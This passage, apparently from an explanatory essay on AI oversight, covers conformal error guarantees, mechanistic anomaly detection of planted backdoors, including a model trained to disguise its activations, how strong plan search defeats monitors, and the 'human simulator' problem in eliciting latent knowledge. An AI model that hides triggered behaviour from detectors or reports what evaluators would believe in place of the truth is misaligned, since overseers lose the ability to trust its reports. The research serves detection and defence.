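The list will contain the doctor's answer at least 90% of the time. The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the 99 films and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new film's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. (Using CT results in step 1 would give a guarantee about the lung itself instead of about agreement with the doctor.)

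This guarantee limits the error rate across all films, but the rate can be much higher among the films that get a single answer. Suppose that for 800 of 1,000 films the list contains both "collapsed" and "not collapsed". Those lists can't be wrong, so all of the 100 permitted errors could fall among the 200 films with a single answer, and half of the answers that the hospital used would be wrong. Newer methods, such as the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), therefore limit the error rate among the answers that the system gives.

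Reducing that error rate requires the model to decline some inputs. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte that if a model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of inputs and the target error rate among its answers is $\alpha$, it must decline at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of the inputs. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time and a target of 5%, that is about 16%. Even a rule that withheld only wrong answers would have to withhold 158 out of 1,000, leaving 42 errors among 842 answers.

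The larger problem for premise 4 is that exchangeability assumes the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. If the hospital buys a different X-ray machine, the guarantee no longer holds, and the procedure gives no warning. Smaller changes can also break it. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models with a target of 90%. The lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time on average when the models ran with the same settings during calibration and use, but the guarantee didn't carry over to different settings, even though the trained models and the questions stayed the same. Conformal methods help control errors inside D, but an overseer needs other evidence that a case is in D.

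### Alarms on unusual internal activity

To find where translation stops working, we have to look inside the model. Christiano and Xu proposed in 2022 that researchers could learn what a model's internal activity looks like on trusted cases, then flag answers the model produces in some other way. This approach, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, would not require understanding the model completely.

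In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested mechanistic anomaly detection on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with "Alice" names and were tested on hard questions with names they hadn't seen.

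The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so Johnston and colleagues could measure detection separately on questions where the two rules agree. On these questions, the predictions match but the model reaches them differently. The table gives average AUROCs for two detectors. The Mahalanobis detector uses only trusted examples, while the quantum entropy detector also uses the unlabelled test questions.

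| Model and detector | Rules give the same answer | Rules give different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, quantum entropy | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Llama, quantum entropy | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, Mahalanobis | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The detectors did about as well when the answers matched as when they didn't, which no comparison of outputs could do. But they may have detected the kind of name in the prompt instead of the faulty rule. When Johnston and colleagues added extra names to make this harder, detection got worse or did not improve on nearly every task.

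Results also depended heavily on the task. Several detectors were perfect on arithmetic. But for the Llama model, the detectors' average performance was close to guessing on questions about city populations and text sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty rules there. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

A method from 2026 has done much better on planted triggers. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they record the model's loss on each trusted example and its loss on the new input, treating its original answer to the new input as correct. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation,

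$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x,\hat{y}; w)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is a trusted example, $\hat{y}$ is the original answer and $w$ stands for the changed weights. A low score triggers the alarm. The reasoning is that a hidden mechanism can coexist with normal behaviour only if it depends mainly on weights that hardly affect the trusted examples.

One model responded with abuse whenever a short biography in the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98 on this model, compared with 0.76 for the best of four detectors that examine activations directly. Another model was trained to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The new method had an AUROC of 1.00 on that model, compared with 0.66 for the Mahalanobis detector.

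These are simple, deliberately planted behaviours in fairly small models. The method also needs much more computing than checking activations, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that needs less computing first and then their method for confirmation.

An overseer's main difficulty is assembling the trusted set. It has to contain cases where both the answer and the mechanism are trustworthy, so the overseer must already have good evidence for premises 2 and 3 on those cases. If most of the trusted films of collapsed lungs show a drain, relying on the drain counts as normal and raises no alarm, whereas an answer that depends on a drain is more likely to stand out if none of them show one.

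### How a search for plans moves the edge

Using a model can change which cases it is later applied to. A hospital that treats collapsed lungs sooner because of a model's alerts will soon have more follow-up X-rays that show chest drains. The effect is stronger when a system searches for plans and uses the model to score them.

Suppose 1% of candidate plans lie outside D. A single random plan is probably safe, but a search over 100 independent ones will include at least one outsider with probability

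$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The search then picks the plan with the highest score, which can favour plans outside D. Suppose the scores of plans inside D follow a bell curve, and the scores of plans outside D have the same average but three times the spread, because the model makes larger errors on them. Plans outside D are then far more likely to have extreme scores. The winner comes from outside D about 18% of the time with 100 candidates, and about 75% of the time with 1,000. A more thorough search therefore makes the model's score less trustworthy, even though the model and the pool of plans haven't changed.

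Real searches are often worse than this, because they tend to generate variations on the best plan so far rather than draw plans independently. One outsider with a high score can therefore lead to many more.

Screening the plans before scoring them helps up to a point. If 1% of candidates are outsiders and a detector catches 95% of them, only 0.05% of candidates are outsiders that get through. But a search over 2,000 candidates brings the chance of including at least one back to 63%. The detector misses these outsiders because they resemble normal plans, and a search with access to the detector's output may learn to produce more of them.

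The search also invalidates abstention guarantees. A threshold calibrated on random plans is valid for another random plan. But the search chose the winning plan for its score, so that plan isn't exchangeable with the calibration plans, even if every candidate came from D.

An overseer can reduce the problem by searching less hard. If the system picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of the plans, the chosen plan in this example is an outsider only about 3% of the time, however many candidates there are. When the scores are right, though, this method lowers the expected score.

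## Carrying a concept past the edge of agreement

An overseer most wants help with cases that people can't predict, such as a plan too complicated for anyone to follow. These cases lie outside D, so the four-premise argument doesn't support trusting the model's concepts there.

If a translation $f$ turns the model's latent into the doctor's on 3,000 films, many other functions match $f$ on those films and differ elsewhere, as "grue" does with "green". Agreement inside D therefore gives the overseer no reason to prefer $f$ to the others on the next unusual film, even though it seems natural to expect $f$ to work there too.

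### Two readers with the same answers

In their story about the diamond, Christiano and colleagues give the AI one more part, a program that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" We can call this program a reader. The developers train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, for instance because a weak AI is operating the vault and its actions are easy to follow. This training could produce either of two readers:

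- The *direct translator* computes its answer from the predictor's latents. If they place the diamond in a robber's pack, the answer is "no".
- The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as the answer.

If people label 1,000 training cases correctly, both readers can match all 1,000 labels. Their answers differ only where a person would be wrong, for example when a plan ends with a photograph of the diamond placed in front of the camera. In that case the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Developers therefore can't tell which reader they have by checking agreement on cases that people judge correctly, however many they check.

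Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabelled 10 of the 1,000 cases, the simulator would still match every label while the translator would match only 990, so training would favour the simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved versions of both points. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn their pattern, every AI that scores as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any top-scoring AI over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The second theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. Both theorems assume that the human and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so the problem would remain even if the AI had all of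 our concepts.

Developers could get around the second theorem if they had a reason, independent of the readers' answers in training, to prefer one of them. Training might favour the simpler reader, but it isn't clear which one is simpler. The translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's latents to human concepts, which could be very long, while the simulator needs a model of how people interpret videos instead.

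The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describes the idea of rewarding readers whose answers vary more. The simulator's answer depends only on the actions and the video, while the translator's can also change with the predictor's other latents. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that uses those latents as a source of random numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible, picks one at random and answers as if it were true. The resulting variation carries no information about the diamond.

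Developers can also tell the model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attached a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, then described a better evaluator when they tested the model. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user had solved a one-digit addition correctly. During training, the model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for endorsing one, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. The test prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, which was outside the training range. The model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs didn't produce the improvement. The test also went only a little beyond the training data, because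 honest answers had already earned more in training whenever endorsing an error earned less than 1 point.

A probe reads the model's internals, but if it learns from human labels it faces the same ambiguity. Inside D, what is true and what people believe are the same, so the probe could be tracking either. There is some evidence that language models represent both. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for what people in a past era believed had a direction nearly perpendicular to that of a truth probe. (As with the truth probes for different tasks, perpendicular directions are only weak evidence of separate concepts.)

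### A method that seems too good to be possible

One argument about the limits of this approach starts by supposing that somebody has solved the problem. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and an easy set $E$ of cases that people can answer perfectly and can recognize as easy. A solution is a method that learns from labelled cases in $E$ and produces a reader with two properties:

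- *Safety.* The reader never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may make the opposite mistake.
- *Helpfulness.* The reader answers "yes" to at least one case outside $E$.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Use the method to get a reader, and find a new case to which it answers "yes".
2. Safety guarantees that this answer is correct, so add the case and its label to the easy set.
3. Apply the method to the larger set to get a second reader. This may require a new predictor, perhaps one trained on different sensors.
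4. Answer "yes" whenever either reader does. Neither is ever wrong when it answers "yes", so the combination is safe too.
5. Repeat. If the method can always extend the set, the process can end only when there are no cases left.

A few labels from familiar cases would then settle the question for every case, however strange. This seems impossible, because the right way to extend a concept often depends on what people want to use it for.

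Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog passes every familiar test of health. Its heart is on the wrong side, but some dogs are born that way and live normally. But many biological molecules, such as proteins and sugars, have left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things on Earth mostly use the same ones. The mirrored dog can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would have called the dog healthy after the operation, and an autopsy would find nothing wrong with its organs.

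Mirroring a diamond would change nothing its owner cares about, and moving or rotating the dog or the diamond is also harmless. A reader therefore has to treat mirroring as important for dogs but not for diamonds, and labels from ordinary cases don't obviously contain that information. Even a reader that stops at the right point needs it. Methods that detect unfamiliar inputs don't provide it, because they measure how unusual a case is, not whether the difference matters to us.

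The argument was not presented as a formal proof, and there are several good replies to it. One is that a process can go on forever without reaching every case. Suppose the question is whether an essay is about astrology, $E$ contains only essays shorter than 100,000 characters, and the method can only remove a space from the end of an essay and classify what is left. Each round adds essays that are one space longer, but the process never classifies an essay with 200,000 characters of actual text. We could rule this out by requiring each round to settle, say, 10% of the remaining cases, which would cover 99% of them after 44 rounds. But that is a much stronger guarantee than extending the concept by one case.

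Perfect safety is also unrealistic. If each round's new labels have a 99% chance of being correct, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all the labels are correct falls to about 37% after 100 rounds. A reader should become less confident as it moves further from the original labels. The developers could train several readers and accept only unanimous answers, but readers that learned from the same labels may make the same mistakes.

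Repetition doesn't add evidence either, because the labels from the first round follow from the original labels and the method's assumptions. Proponents reply that the original labels might already contain enough information to settle every case, in which case repetition would only work out the consequences. That is possible, but the problem of "green" and "grue" still applies. If two meanings fit every case in $E$ but give different answers for a new one, a safe reader can't answer "yes" to it unless the method assumes that one of the meanings is wrong.

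This reply is probably the most damaging, because it applies from the first round. No method can be both safe and helpful, even once, without assumptions about how concepts extend. Those assumptions supply part of the information about strange cases, so it is less puzzling that the labels didn't contain it. Ordinary machine learning also relies on such assumptions, but it comes with no guarantee of never being wrong.

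The concept may also not settle some cases, such as whether the diamond is in the vault after a robber grinds it to dust and leaves the dust there. A reader could answer "unclear", and the planner could look for plans that lead to a clear "yes". Then not every case has to be settled, but the reader still has to recognize the unclear cases, and the mirrored dog doesn't look like one.

An overseer can protect against some of these cases by asking about consequences. "Will the dog be alive in two months?" is about something observable, and an accurate predictor would give the right answer even to someone who knows nothing about mirrored molecules. But the overseer has to think of the question and trust that nobody will tamper with the evidence used to answer it.

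### From easy questions to hard ones

Since researchers can't score a probe on questions that nobody can answer, they can instead train it on easy questions and test it on hard ones whose answers they left out of its training. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) set up an early test of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using forerunners of the models that Johnston and colleagues later studied. In these models too, "Alice" in a prompt called for correct answers and "Bob" for systematic errors. For example, Bob's rule for addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

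Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. The share ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging the sentiment of reviews, leaving out two tasks where the difference was too small to measure the share well. The choice of layer mattered, because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false answers.

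These results are encouraging, but they don't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Alice's answers are correct on hard questions as well as easy ones, so the experiment has no equivalent of a person whose judgement fails on harder questions. A probe could succeed by predicting Alice's answers.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, made the step harder in more realistic ways. For one method, they trained a probe on simple comparisons of numbers and applied it to much harder tasks. They also tested methods that use no correct labels. One task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the researchers added to the prompt that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. On statements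 by politicians and other public figures, the probe and nearly all the other methods tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

The probe did better at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. An overseer who had tested the probe only on number comparisons could not have predicted which tasks it would work on.

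Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle of its scale. Instead, the probe and the methods without labels were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. They would therefore be poor at detecting cases where a concept doesn't apply.

Removing the human labels doesn't solve the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of answers that fit together well according to the model itself. The method can't find a concept that isn't prominent in the model. In a task designed to show this, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model had no way to discover. Mallen and colleagues found a different weakness in two types of probe that learn mostly without labels. Training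 these probes on all the questions, instead of only Alice's easy ones, lowered the share of the difference recovered from 54% to 15% for one type and to 36% for the other.

How far a concept is carried past the edge of D also matters. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty. They then trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The improvement was largest for groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. The study retrained whole models, so it is only indirect evidence about probes, but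 it suggests that success one step past the edge of D is weak evidence of success five steps past it.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were mostly poor guides to which questions were difficult for the models. A question slightly beyond human ability could therefore be much harder for a model than the questions before it, or no harder. An overseer who plans to move outwards gradually would need to measure each step by its difficulty for the model as well as for people.

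### Keeping several extensions open

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed concept extrapolation, which starts from the premise that the labels don't determine how a concept applies to new cases. The system builds several versions of the concept that all fit the familiar cases. When the versions classify a new case differently, the system asks a person or chooses an action acceptable under every version. DivDis, which trains several classifiers to disagree on unlabelled data, is one way to build the versions.

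"Has normally formed organs" and "can live on ordinary food" both fit every dog the owner has seen. They give different answers for the mirrored dog, so the system would ask which one the owner cares about. The owner can answer without knowing any chemistry. This also addresses the puzzle about where the information comes from, because the person supplies it when a case requires it.

The same approach could help with the two readers. If the system's versions included both the direct translator and the human simulator, the overseer would not have to know which was which. A plan that made one answer "yes" and the other "no" would be suspicious, and the overseer could reject it.

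The difficulty is making sure that the right version is on the list. A system that considered only a dog's organs, pulse and weight would find that all its versions of "healthy" agreed about the mirrored dog. The person also has to understand the question, which may be impossible if the versions differ only in some detail of a plan that nobody can follow.

### Teaching people the model's concepts

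The overseer can also enlarge D by teaching people to make predictions that only the model could make before. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. They looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

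They first searched for directions in AlphaZero's representations that were connected with its plans. For each concept, they looked for the vector $v$ with the smallest total size of entries, $\min\lVert v\rVert_1$, that still met conditions based on the program's play. This favours vectors with few non-zero entries, and so removes irrelevant information. They then filtered the results in two ways:

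- *Novelty.* A concept had to contain information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
- *Teachability.* The researchers had to be able to teach the concept to another AI that lacked it, and it had to help that AI with a task.

For each remaining concept, the researchers selected chess positions that illustrated it. In one of these positions, most players would capture a pawn and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side.

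The grandmasters learned from the examples, without verbal definitions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its play than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against traditional chess principles.

On these positions, teaching brought the players' choices closer to the program's. But the study is small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Finding the same move also doesn't prove that a player has the same concept, so the players' comments are useful evidence alongside their scores.

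Chess is probably a favourable case. The best players may already be close to understanding what AlphaZero has learned, and the researchers chose chess partly because ideas are easier to check there than in science or medicine. Doctors who learned a new concept from an X-ray model might only learn to copy its mistakes, as people did when Shi and colleagues showed them the model's candidate answers.

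A hospital could guard against this by asking the trained doctors to predict the outcomes of new cases without seeing the model's output. If their predictions matched the model's and later CT scans confirmed them, the hospital could add cases of that kind to D, though it would still have to check the other three premises for those cases. Concepts that nobody manages to learn would stay outside D.
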